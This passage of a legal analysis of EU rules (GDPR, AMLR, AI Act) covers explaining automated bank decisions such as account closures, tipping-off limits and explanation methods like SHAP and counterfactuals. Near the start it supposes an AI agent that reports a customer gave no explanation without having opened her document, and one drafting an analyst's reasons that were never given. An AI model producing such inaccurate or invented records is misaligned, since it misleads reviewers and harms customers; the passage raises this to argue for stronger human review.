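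That is harder to show than with an ordinary score, because a score leaves the investigation to the analyst, whereas the agent has already selected and interpreted the evidence. Suppose the importer sent the bank a contract that explains the payments, but the agent never opened the attachment. Its report might state that she gave no explanation. An analyst who checks the report only for internal consistency will find nothing wrong, and may trust it more if it is well written. The experiment with clinicians suggests that this is a real danger.

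To meet the law's requirements, the analyst needs direct access to the source material, not just the agent's summary. Each factual statement in the report should link to the payment or document behind it. The bank should also keep a log of what the agent searched, what it failed to open and what it left out. The analyst should check the facts on which the closure depends and look for an innocent explanation in the original file, but does not have to repeat the whole investigation.

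It would help if the analyst read the payments and the customer's documents and recorded a provisional view before seeing the agent's recommendation. If the two differ, the analyst should be free to reject the recommendation, ask the importer for more information or start again. The analyst should give their own reasons for the final decision. If the agent drafts them, the file will contain a convincing record of human reasoning that never happened, and a court applying the Amsterdam approach should give it little weight.

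Meaningful review reduces the time that an AI agent saves. A bank might expect an analyst who used to investigate five account closures a day to approve 100 with an agent's help. That leaves just over four minutes for each, so the review is very unlikely to be meaningful. At ten or fifteen a day it could be, because the agent still does the slow work of collecting records. A second AI system that checks the first may catch mistakes, but it does not count as human intervention.

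The bank can automate much more when the agent proposes to close an alert, and keep its analysts for cases that could lead to a customer losing an account. It would have to ensure that no alert moves from the first group to the second without a full review. For example, the agent might close an alert with the note "low concern, but unusual business model", and a later agent might cite that note as a reason to end the relationship. The analyst would then need to check the original payments rather than accept the note as fact.

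## What the right to an explanation requires

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR obliges a bank to explain an automated decision, such as closing the importer's account. They disagreed because the regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves, and the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation.

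In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. They thought that Articles 13 to 15 covered only how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. Their best textual argument was that Article 15 uses the same words as Article 13, and a company has to give the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain.

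Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information about the logic is "meaningful" only if an ordinary person can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They read Articles 13 to 15 as providing a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. They also doubted the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision, since someone who knows how a model works and what data went into it can usually work out how it reached its result.

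Others thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars expected little from the right even if it existed, because so many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises 2017 work by Edwards and Veale, who raised the practical objection that a company can accurately say which factors mattered and still give the person nothing they can use to contest, correct or object.

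### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice settled the main question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated credit assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. The company added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that her credit standing was very good according to the information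 she had received, even though the operator had refused her for poor credit.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the company had to disclose at least the data it used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

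The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. People can contest an automated decision under Article 22(3) only if they understand the reasons for it, so Article 15(1)(h) must entitle them to those reasons. Citing recital 71 in support, the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced (paragraph 57). This interpretation is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

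The Court said the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form (paragraph 58). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either (59). The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the company must explain this however complex the system is (61). For profiling like that in CK's case, a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (62).

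Paragraph 62 is attractive to companies because such a statement is short. But the Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient, so a company cannot assume that one sentence of this kind will always be enough.

The expert's list largely meets this test, apart from the formula. CK can get her data under the general right of access. The values and intervals could help her if the company explained them in plain terms, such as how many years older she would have had to be to reach the next band. The Court did not order a list of other people's scores. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

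The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the judgment. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the unfavourable one the operator received, if the Vienna court confirmed that there were two results. A bank would have the same problem if it made decisions with a complex model but took the reasons in its letters from a simpler points table. The bank also has to be able to reconstruct a decision later. If it retrains its model every month and overwrites the old version, it cannot reliably explain in June how the model reached a decision in March.

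### An explanation the importer could use

Suppose the fraud model refuses the importer's instant transfer of €18,000, the supplier cancels the order as a result, and Article 22 applies. The bank could answer her request by writing that its security systems consider many factors, including the amount and the recipient. That answer would be about as informative as "equal weighting". The bank could also send her a spreadsheet of the model's 400 weights, which would be accurate but useless to her.

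A better answer would explain that the software compared the transfer with the importer's payments over the past year. It would list the facts that raised the score most: she had never paid this supplier, the amount was six times her previous largest transfer, and she had logged in from a new phone. It would add that the software would have let the payment through if she had used her old phone. She could then reply that she replaced her phone on Tuesday and confirmed the change in the app, which the model evidently did not take into account.

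The bank has to choose which change in the data to mention, since several might have reversed the result. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes two uses for a statement of what would have changed the outcome. An applicant who is told that cancelling a credit card would have led to approval can act on it. If the statement is that being under 50 would have led to approval, the applicant can't change their age but can use the information in a discrimination claim. In compliance the second use is more valuable, because telling customers how to avoid the next alert also helps criminals.

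Górski thinks that even a good technical explanation of how a decision was calculated is not enough, and that the right to an explanation should also include a legal justification, meaning the reasons that make the decision acceptable. This view has some merit, because the importer may understand that her new phone raised the score and still want to know why that justified refusing her payment. The judgment does not clearly require the bank to answer that question, though the bank would need an answer as soon as she contested the refusal. But a justification cannot replace the explanation, because a bank can nearly always find a respectable reason for refusing a payment, including one that its software did not use.

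### Fines for failing to explain

Authorities were enforcing the duty before the Court ruled. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over a rejected credit card application. The Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and reports that its software rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income. When the customer asked why, the bank refused to give comprehensible reasons, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* on the city's portal. The privacy association IAPP quotes the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, as saying that companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

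Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, announced a similar case in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* on 30 September 2025. It fined a financial company €492,000 after the company did not adequately answer several customers who asked why its software had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedure. The Hamburg commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that anyone who lets software decide about people must be able to explain the main reasons clearly.

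Both authorities acted because customers asked for reasons after a refusal and did not get them. A bank with a valid exception under Article 22(2) can therefore still be fined for explaining a refusal poorly.

In 2025, the Austrian authority ordered both the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft to disclose information after the supplier rejected a customer because of the agency's score, PPC Land reports. A bank that buys fraud scores should expect that both it and its vendor will have to disclose information, and should not plan to answer customers by referring them to the vendor.

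These fines are small for a bank. NatWest's penalty for poor monitoring of one customer's accounts was more than 500 times the Hamburg fine, so a compliance department that compares the two risks will not put explanations first. The German cases were also unusually easy for customers to spot, because people with good incomes and clean credit records can tell that a rejection looks wrong. The importer, by contrast, does not know what a normal money-laundering score would be for a furniture business. The lack of similar published fines over compliance alerts is therefore only weak evidence that banks explain them well.

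### The GDPR, the AMLR and the AI Act compared

From July 2027 the importer will have a second right to an explanation, under Article 76(5)(c) of the AMLR. Its wording, "an explanation of the decision reached by the obliged entity", is very close to recital 71 of the GDPR. Scholars argued over that phrase in 2017 because it appeared only in a recital. It will be in a binding article under the AMLR, at least for money-laundering checks.

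The AMLR does not define "explanation". A court would probably draw on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since the explanation serves the same purpose of letting someone challenge a decision. But what must be explained is slightly different, because Article 15(1)(h) concerns the logic of the automated process and Article 76(5)(c) concerns the bank's decision, which may also rest on an analyst's reasons.

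The AI Act adds a third right. Under Article 86, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, but the European Union's *Recital 171* (2024) refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a minor contribution from AI would probably not be enough.

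| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 76(5)(c) AMLR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The person whose data the company processes | The customer, including a company | The person the decision affects |
| Decisions covered | Automated decisions under Article 22(1) | An obliged entity's decisions under the AMLR that result from automation or AI | Decisions with significant effects that use a high-risk system listed in Annex III |
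| If a person really made the decision | No right to the logic, on the usual reading | The right remains | The right remains if the AI output was the main basis |
| What the answer must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The decision reached | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Main gap in compliance | Decisions with meaningful human review | Suspicious transaction reports, and people who are not customers | Fraud detection and money-laundering checks |
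| Usable from | May 2018 | 10 July 2027 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 will be of little help to the importer, because the list of high-risk systems in Annex III covers credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and does not mention money-laundering checks. Article 86 is more relevant to a company's own staff, since the list includes some systems that monitor workers or help decide on dismissals.

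Even for credit, the scope of Article 86 is disputed. Article 86(3) excludes the right to the extent that other EU law already provides it. Górski argues that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks. The law firm Clyde & Co reads the exclusion more narrowly in relation to the GDPR. Its *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) argues that Article 86 still applies where Article 22 of the GDPR does not, and that the duty to explain the AI system's role goes beyond what the GDPR requires. The words "to the extent" favour Clyde & Co's approach, which would let borrowers keep any protection that Article 86 adds to other EU law. A contribution published by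 AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR's.

Guides from before the 2026 amendments, including Clyde & Co's and one from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), say that Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 without mentioning Article 86. It also provides that the AI Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, even if Article 86 has applied since August, nobody can rely on it against a private company before December 2027, and a bank that leaves an older scoring model largely unchanged may stay outside it for longer.

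Courts have started referring questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Sofia court asked whether the article lets a customer learn how software calculated phone bills, and whether a judge can demand the source code. The Court of Justice rejected a second set of questions from the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information. In another reference, C-245/25, which EU Law Radar reproduces, a court asks whether it is enough that an expert has checked the system's result. It should not be enough, because a customer who is told only that somebody checked a score still doesn't know what part the score played in the decision.

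### When a person took part in the decision

Suppose an analyst properly reviews the importer's file in January 2027 and closes her account. The decision falls outside Article 22, so the importer cannot rely on Article 15(1)(h) as the Court has interpreted it. Article 76(5) of the AMLR does not apply yet, and Article 86 does not cover the system. She would have had a stronger right to an explanation if software had closed the account by itself.

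The importer still has the other rights in Article 15. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court distinguished the right to an explanation from the right of access to the data. CK's right to see her data and the credit profile the operator had used came from the opening words of Article 15(1), which apply however a company reaches its decision. The importer can therefore ask for her risk rating, the alerts about her and the data behind them, unless the tipping-off ban or another restriction prevents it. She can probably ask for the analyst's assessment too, because the Court held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam are the candidate's personal data.

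This access is useful for finding mistakes but much less useful for understanding a decision. The importer might discover that the bank recorded the wrong country for her main supplier and have it corrected. But she would not know whether the error influenced the closure, so she could not tell whether correcting it gave her a reason to ask for the account back.

She has three ways to argue for more. The first is that the review was not meaningful, which would bring the closure back under Article 22. The second is that the analyst relied so heavily on the risk rating that the rating was itself an automated decision, as in SCHUFA. These two arguments depend on facts that only the bank has.

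Her remaining argument is that Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions under Article 22, which could leave room for an explanation in other cases where profiling seriously affects someone. The argument is reasonable, since fairness and transparency apply to all processing, but the Court's ruling covers only decisions within Article 22(1). A bank that refuses to explain would have the safer legal position for now.

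A customer whose payment is stopped may not need the GDPR to get an explanation. The EU's current payment services directive requires a bank that refuses a payment order to tell the customer and, if possible, give the reasons, unless another law forbids it. This duty applies whether software or an employee refused the payment. But "if possible" is a weaker standard than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and a bank might meet it with a statement like "we could not verify the recipient".

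The AMLR will close most of this gap for money-laundering decisions in July 2027, because Article 76(5)(c) applies even when an analyst made the final decision with the help of AI. The bank will then have to explain its actual reasons. If the model flagged the importer's four payments but the analyst closed her account because she never sent the invoices, the explanation should be about the invoices. A list of the model's most important factors would mislead her. If the analyst relied only on the rating, the bank will have to explain the rating, and will find it hard to maintain that a person made the decision.

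## When an explanation may be withheld

A bank that has to explain why it closed the importer's account may want to withhold part of the explanation because it could reveal a trade secret, tell her that the bank has reported her, or show criminals how to avoid detection. Banks tend to raise these concerns together, but the law treats them differently, and none justifies refusing to give any explanation.

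### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more about her credit assessment. Austrian law supported this argument by excluding access "as a rule" where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A vendor's scoring formula would usually qualify. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

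The Court of Justice held that the company cannot settle this conflict by itself. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The interests must be weighed case by case, so a member state may not fix the result in advance, and the Austrian rule is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

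The judgment does not make clear when the company has to hand over the information. Read literally, it would require a bank to send the authority a file every time the bank left something out of an answer. It seems more workable for the duty to begin when a customer complains or sues. But a customer can only complain about an omission she knows of, so the bank should tell her that it has withheld something and why.

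Real conflicts between trade secrets and the right to an explanation should be fairly rare, because the Court does not require disclosure of the formula. The importer needs to know that her new phone and the size of the transfer counted against her, and neither fact is the vendor's trade secret.

### The tipping-off ban

The tipping-off ban leaves the bank much less choice. From July 2027, Article 73(1) of the European Union's AMLR will forbid a bank to tell the customer or a third person any of the following:

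- that it is sending, will send or has sent information to the financial intelligence unit;
- that a money-laundering analysis is under way or may follow;
- that it is assessing or has assessed transactions under Article 69, the article on reporting suspicions.

According to Recital 145, authorities need secrecy to freeze and seize assets, a suspicious transaction does not indicate a crime, and disclosure could damage the reputation of the people involved. Protecting reputation is a weak reason not to tell the importer herself, though it is a good reason not to tell her suppliers.

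The exception for reports in Article 76(5)(c) is consistent with this ban, but it does not mention other decisions the bank takes at the same time. Closing the account is a separate decision with its own right to an explanation, even if the same suspicion led to both the report and the closure.

Until July 2027, the ban comes from national laws that implement Article 39 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/849* (2015). Article 39 covers reports and analyses but does not expressly mention the bank's own assessment of transactions. The AMLR adds that assessment, which could matter in practice because some banks now tell customers that a monitoring system flagged a payment.

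### The conditions in Article 23 GDPR

Keeping a report secret restricts the customer's right of access, and Article 23 of the GDPR sets conditions for such restrictions. A restriction must come from EU or national legislation, so a bank cannot create one in its terms and conditions. The legislation must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate for an aim listed in Article 23, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. Where relevant, it must also specify matters such as the restriction's scope and safeguards against abuse. People have a right to know about the restriction unless telling them would defeat its purpose.

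Article 41(4) of the European Union's current directive requires member states to pass such restrictions, as far as they are necessary and proportionate. The Dutch anti-money-laundering act, for example, lets a bank set aside the right of access as far as necessary to keep a report confidential.

The AMLR's chapter on data protection has no equivalent article. Recital 157 says only that restrictions under Article 23 "might therefore be justified". Banks will probably argue that the tipping-off ban is itself such a restriction. That seems right for the report, since a bank cannot hand it over without breaking the ban. A bank that withholds the rest of the customer's file would be safer if a national law authorised it to do so.

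Recital 157 also describes an indirect check, in which the importer asks the data protection authority to examine whether the bank processed her data lawfully. The authority can tell her that it has examined the processing and what it concluded. She still would not get an explanation, but the authority could read the whole file.

### Writing to a customer after a report

Suppose the importer sent invoices for her four large payments, but the analyst found the invoices unconvincing, reported the payments and decided to close her account. The bank cannot give a missing document as the reason for closing it, because she sent everything the bank asked for.

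The bank may tell her when the account will close, which contract term it relies on and how she can complain. It can also give her the facts behind the decision. The letter might refer to payments she already knows about, stating that four large ones arrived in March from a new buyer, that most of the money left within a day, and that this did not match the business she had described.

The bank may not tell her that it has reported her or that an investigation may follow. It should not deny having made a report either. The denial would be false here, and if the bank routinely reassured customers it had not reported, customers who received no reassurance could infer that they had been reported.

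A customer who reads that letter may well guess what the bank suspects. But the ban covers specific facts about reports, analyses and assessments, not everything from which a customer could infer them. Otherwise, closing the account could itself count as tipping off. From July 2027, the bank will have to word such letters more carefully. It can base "The payments do not match the business you described" on ordinary customer due diligence, but "we assessed your payments for money laundering" comes very close to what Article 73(1) forbids.

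The bank might write more vaguely that the account "no longer fits our risk appetite". That could be true but still mislead her, because she might conclude that the bank had stopped serving furniture importers and never send the shipping documents that would have cleared the matter up. Blaming her low balance would be false. The ban requires the bank to withhold certain facts, but it does not permit the bank to invent a reason, and the GDPR still requires fairness and transparency. A sensible test is whether she would still consider the letter honest if she later read the file.

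The same applies to a delayed payment. Under Article 71 of the AMLR, the bank must hold a suspicious payment until it has reported the payment and followed any instructions from the authorities. If the authorities don't instruct it otherwise within three working days, it may let the payment through. In the meantime, the bank can tell the customer, "We cannot complete this payment yet and will update you by Thursday", but it should not falsely blame a technical fault.

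The bank also has to word its letters to other customers in the same way. If it gives detailed reasons to everyone except the people it has reported, a vague letter tips them off. One solution is for every closure letter to describe the relevant facts and state that the law may prevent the bank from disclosing some information.

### Unexplained closures before complaints bodies

In January 2025, Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected the argument that the tipping-off ban prevents a bank from explaining a closure. A man had opened an account with the online bank bunq in February 2024. Five weeks later, bunq closed it with immediate effect. In its message, the bank cited "unusual activities" and "service misuse for illegal activities" but did not identify any payment. It then held his money for four months. He said it was €14,000 from an inheritance.

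Bunq argued that the ban prevented it from explaining further. Kifid disagreed because the ban protects the report, and Dutch law does not require a bank to keep secret its reason for ending the relationship, even when that reason is a suspicious transaction. Bunq's terms allowed immediate closure only in twelve listed situations, and without an explanation it could not show that its suspicion was justified. During the proceedings, bunq added that the man no longer lived in the European Economic Area, which was one of the twelve situations. Kifid accepted that this was true but held that it could not justify a closure that bunq had originally based on a different reason. It decided that bunq should restore the relationship within four weeks.

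The customer had chosen a non-binding procedure, so the decision did not bind either side. It also rests on contract law rather than on the right to an explanation. This partly helps customers, because it does not matter whether software or an employee closed the account. If a bank keeps its reason for closing an account secret, it may be unable to prove that it had a reason.

Banks do better in disputes when they can give a reason. In a binding decision of March 2026, Kifid (2026) upheld bunq's closure of an account over cryptocurrency investments and signs of improper use. Goodwin's *Anti–Money Laundering (AML)* describes a French dispute from September 2024 over a securities account that a firm closed because the client had not updated her personal information. A bank can state that reason without revealing anything about a report. These are only a few cases, and both Dutch decisions concern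 the same bank, so they do not show how often customers elsewhere in the EU receive a proper explanation.

### Does the law protect detection rules?

The man whose account bunq closed in 2024 also asked for the results of the bank's investigation. Kifid rejected this request because it thought the file could reveal what triggers the monitoring system and so undermine it.

It cited a September 2024 ruling of the Hague District Court, which A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Hague Court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case* summarises. Bunq had asked a customer to document his income and blocked his account before the deadline, but unblocked it the day he sent the documents. When he then asked for his data, bunq gave him his risk score and the online sources it had consulted, among other things, but not the reasons for the investigation or the logic of the monitoring system.

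The court found no automated decision because employees had decided what to do after the software automatically flagged a payment, so Article 15(1)(h) did not apply. The court seems to have accepted bunq's own description of its employees' role, which is less than the Amsterdam appeal court had demanded from Uber the year before. It also allowed bunq to withhold further details under a Dutch provision on preventing crime. It considered that the customer had received some explanation, because he knew that a payment had caused the investigation and could look at all his payments.

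That explains little, since he still had to guess which payment it referred to. It may be enough for a block that ended as soon as he sent his documents, but it would not help someone contest a permanent closure.

No provision of the GDPR, the current directive or the AMLR protects detection rules as such. A bank has to fit them under a rule written for something else:

- **Trade secrets** can protect a vendor's model. A bank's own cash threshold is a doubtful case, because the bank keeps it secret to stop criminals, not obviously for its commercial value.
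- **The tipping-off ban** covers what the bank has done about a particular customer's transactions, not the general rules it uses to find them.
- **Crime prevention** is the best fit, but Article 23 requires legislation. The Dutch provision largely repeats the grounds listed in Article 23, which leaves the bank to judge for itself what secrecy is necessary.

A&O Shearman suggests that banks could also use Article 15(4) of the GDPR, which protects the rights and freedoms of others when a person asks for a copy of their data. But a bank that uses it to protect trade secrets should expect to have to show the information to the authority or court, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires. That judgment came five months after the Hague court's ruling. A court should arguably also examine the information when a bank relies on crime prevention, because otherwise nobody can tell whether disclosure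 would really help criminals.

The danger depends heavily on how much detail the explanation contains. If the importer can learn that a transfer of €14,900 would have gone through, so can a criminal, who will then split payments to stay under the threshold. A short statement of what would have changed the result, which the Court of Justice thought might satisfy CK, is therefore the riskiest form of explanation for a bank. Telling the importer that the money left her account within a day is much less risky, because general patterns like this one are already well known and AMLA must issue guidelines on indicators of suspicious behaviour by July 2027. A bank can usually name the facts that mattered and leave out the thresholds.

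From July 2027, banks will have a weaker case for refusing to explain an account closure on the ground that the explanation could help customers evade detection. Article 76(5)(c) of the AMLR makes an exception for reports of suspicious activity, but not for detection rules. A national restriction under Article 23 of the GDPR can limit GDPR rights, but its own terms do not allow it to limit a separate right in the AMLR. A bank may still be able to omit its thresholds, because it has to explain the decision, not the whole system.

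### Abusive requests

A bank may also suspect that a customer is asking for data in bad faith. Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a company charge a fee for an "excessive" request or refuse it. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC*, Case C-526/24, the Court of Justice held on 19 March 2026 that even a first request can be excessive.

A man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of a German optician and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly did this to companies and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000. The Court held that a company may refuse a request if it demonstrates that the requester had an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a claim. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence.

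The judgment will rarely help a bank refuse a request. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the relevant circumstances include whether the person provided the data without having to, why they did so, and how soon afterwards they made the request. The importer gave the bank her data because the law required it, and she is asking because she lost her account. A criminal who wants to learn the detection rules might be acting abusively, but the bank would have to prove it. Identical requests from ten linked accounts might be enough proof. Even then, the bank could hardly explain its refusal without revealing what it suspects.

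A company that wrongly refuses a request may also have to pay compensation. The Court confirmed that people can claim it for a breach of the right of access, including for uncertainty about whether a company has processed their data. They must show that they actually suffered the damage and that their own conduct was not its main cause.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make refusal easier. As the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) explains, a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that someone was abusing their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, the justification for the lower standard is that abusive conduct lies outside the company's sphere of influence. This has some merit, since a company cannot directly know a customer's intentions, but the Court's test already allows it to rely on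 circumstantial evidence. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked legislators to keep the current burden of proof and to require an abusive intention.

The words "purposes other than the protection of their data" are the bigger problem, because many legitimate requests have such a purpose. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and reports that the European Trade Union Institute has criticised the proposal. The importer mainly wants her account back, and a bank could argue that this is not data protection either, although a court should still ask whether she was abusing her right. Legislators have time to clarify this, since Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament is not due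 to agree its position until February 2027.

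## Whether technical explanation methods meet the legal standard

A bank can explain a decision only if it knows how its software reached the result. An employee can look up a fixed rule, but when a model combines hundreds of inputs, even its developers may be unable to say why one customer scored 0.73 and another 0.41, so banks use additional software to produce reasons. To meet the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, those reasons must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data.

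Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. A counterfactual shows what change in the data would have changed the result. Instead of using these methods, a bank can choose a model simple enough for people to read directly.

### One risk score explained in three ways

Suppose a bank estimates money-laundering risk with a logistic regression that has only three inputs:

z = −4 + 0.6 × cash + 1.2 × country + 0.8 × new account

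"Cash" is the customer's monthly cash deposits in thousands of euros. "Country" is 1 if she makes payments to a high-risk country and 0 otherwise. "New account" is 1 if her account is less than a year old. The model turns z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and the system flags anyone whose probability is above 0.5, which is the same as z being above 0.

The importer deposits €5,000 a month from her shop, pays a supplier in a high-risk country and opened her account six months ago. Her z is −4 + 3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so the system flags her.

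An employee can read the reasons for the flag straight from the formula. The customer's cash deposits added 3 points, the country payments 1.2 and the new account 0.8. The system flags anyone with more than 4 points, and she had 5.

Feature attribution measures how far each input moved her score away from a typical customer's. The best-known version uses Shapley values, a method from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between her score and the typical one. The Shapley value of input i is

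φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the importer's values and the rest have other customers' values. The second bracket is therefore the change from adding input i to S. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over every possible order of adding the inputs.

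Suppose the average customer deposits €1,000 in cash, 10% of customers pay someone in a high-risk country and 20% have a new account:

| Input | Importer | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (thousands of euros) | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Payments to a high-risk country | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 |
| Account under a year old | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

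The attributions add up to 4.12, the difference between the importer's z of 1 and the average z of −3.12. The order in which the inputs are added doesn't affect the attributions, because each input always changes z by the same amount, but it does matter if the bank measures changes in the probability instead. If the bank starts from an imaginary customer with average values, the country payments raise the probability by 7 percentage points when added first and by 25 when added last. Their Shapley value, the average over all orders, is about 17 points.

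Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of sets doubles with every extra input. A model with 30 inputs has over 500 million sets for each input. SHAP, the standard software, therefore often estimates the values from a sample, although it has a faster method for models built from decision trees. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) describes an alternative method, LIME, which samples cases similar to the importer's, fits a simple model to the original model's results for those cases, and uses the simple model to explain the original.

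A counterfactual is easier to understand. Without the payments to a high-risk country, the importer's z would have been −0.2 and her probability 0.45, so the system would not have flagged her. It also would not have flagged her if she had deposited about €3,330 in cash instead of €5,000. An older account would not have been enough by itself, because her z would still have been 0.2.

All of these answers are true, but they would give her different impressions. Cash has by far the largest attribution, but a counterfactual can mention only the country payments. Her account's age has a positive attribution, yet changing it would not have helped her. A money launderer could also learn from the cash counterfactual how much to deposit, so a bank allowed to keep its thresholds secret would leave it out.

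Attributions also depend on the comparison group. Suppose the bank compares the importer with other furniture importers, who deposit €4,000 in cash on average. Among them, 60% pay someone in a high-risk country and 20% have a new account. Her attributions are then 0.6 for cash, 0.48 for the country payments and 0.64 for the new account. The account's age is now the main reason, although neither the model nor her data has changed.

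### Applying the Court's test

Counterfactuals have the clearest support in the judgment, since the Court thought a statement of this kind could be enough for a credit profile. They are also easy to check, because the bank can run the altered data through the same model. But the country counterfactual leaves out the cash deposits, which contributed most to the importer's score, so it is hard to call it an explanation of the "principles" applied to her data. A court should be slower to accept a single counterfactual when the bank chose it from several.

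Attributions help the importer understand which of her data counted, which the Court also requires, but the number 2.4 would mean nothing to her. SHAP also calculates its numbers by scoring made-up combinations of her data and other people's, which the bank's system did not do when it flagged her. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) treats attributions as evidence about a model rather than a record of its computation. A bank could probably still base an adequate explanation on attributions if it put them into words, said whom it had compared her with, and checked that changing the facts it named changes the score.

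The explanation and the procedure are the same only for the simple model. The bank cannot just send her the formula, but it can tell her which factors counted, whether each counted for or against her, and roughly how much.

A simple model also makes it easier to meet a standard that Sweden's data protection authority applied to Klarna Bank. Mike reports that the authority fined Klarna in March 2022 over how it explained its automated credit decisions and fraud detection. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. In the example, the system flags everyone who deposits more than about €6,670 in cash a month, because that alone outweighs the −4. An employee can quickly work this out from the formula, but not from the importer's own attributions. A bank should know this figure, though one that monitors for money laundering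 would have good reason not to publish it.

### Disagreement between methods and between runs

An explanation of what a system actually did should not depend on which explanation software the bank bought, but it often does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the factors in the same order of importance. It adds that the methods often calculate different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does little to help the importer, who receives one letter and can't tell which quantity it reports.

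Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them quite differently, and LIME's top input was only eleventh under SHAP. A bank that lists its main reasons without ranking them would avoid some of this problem.

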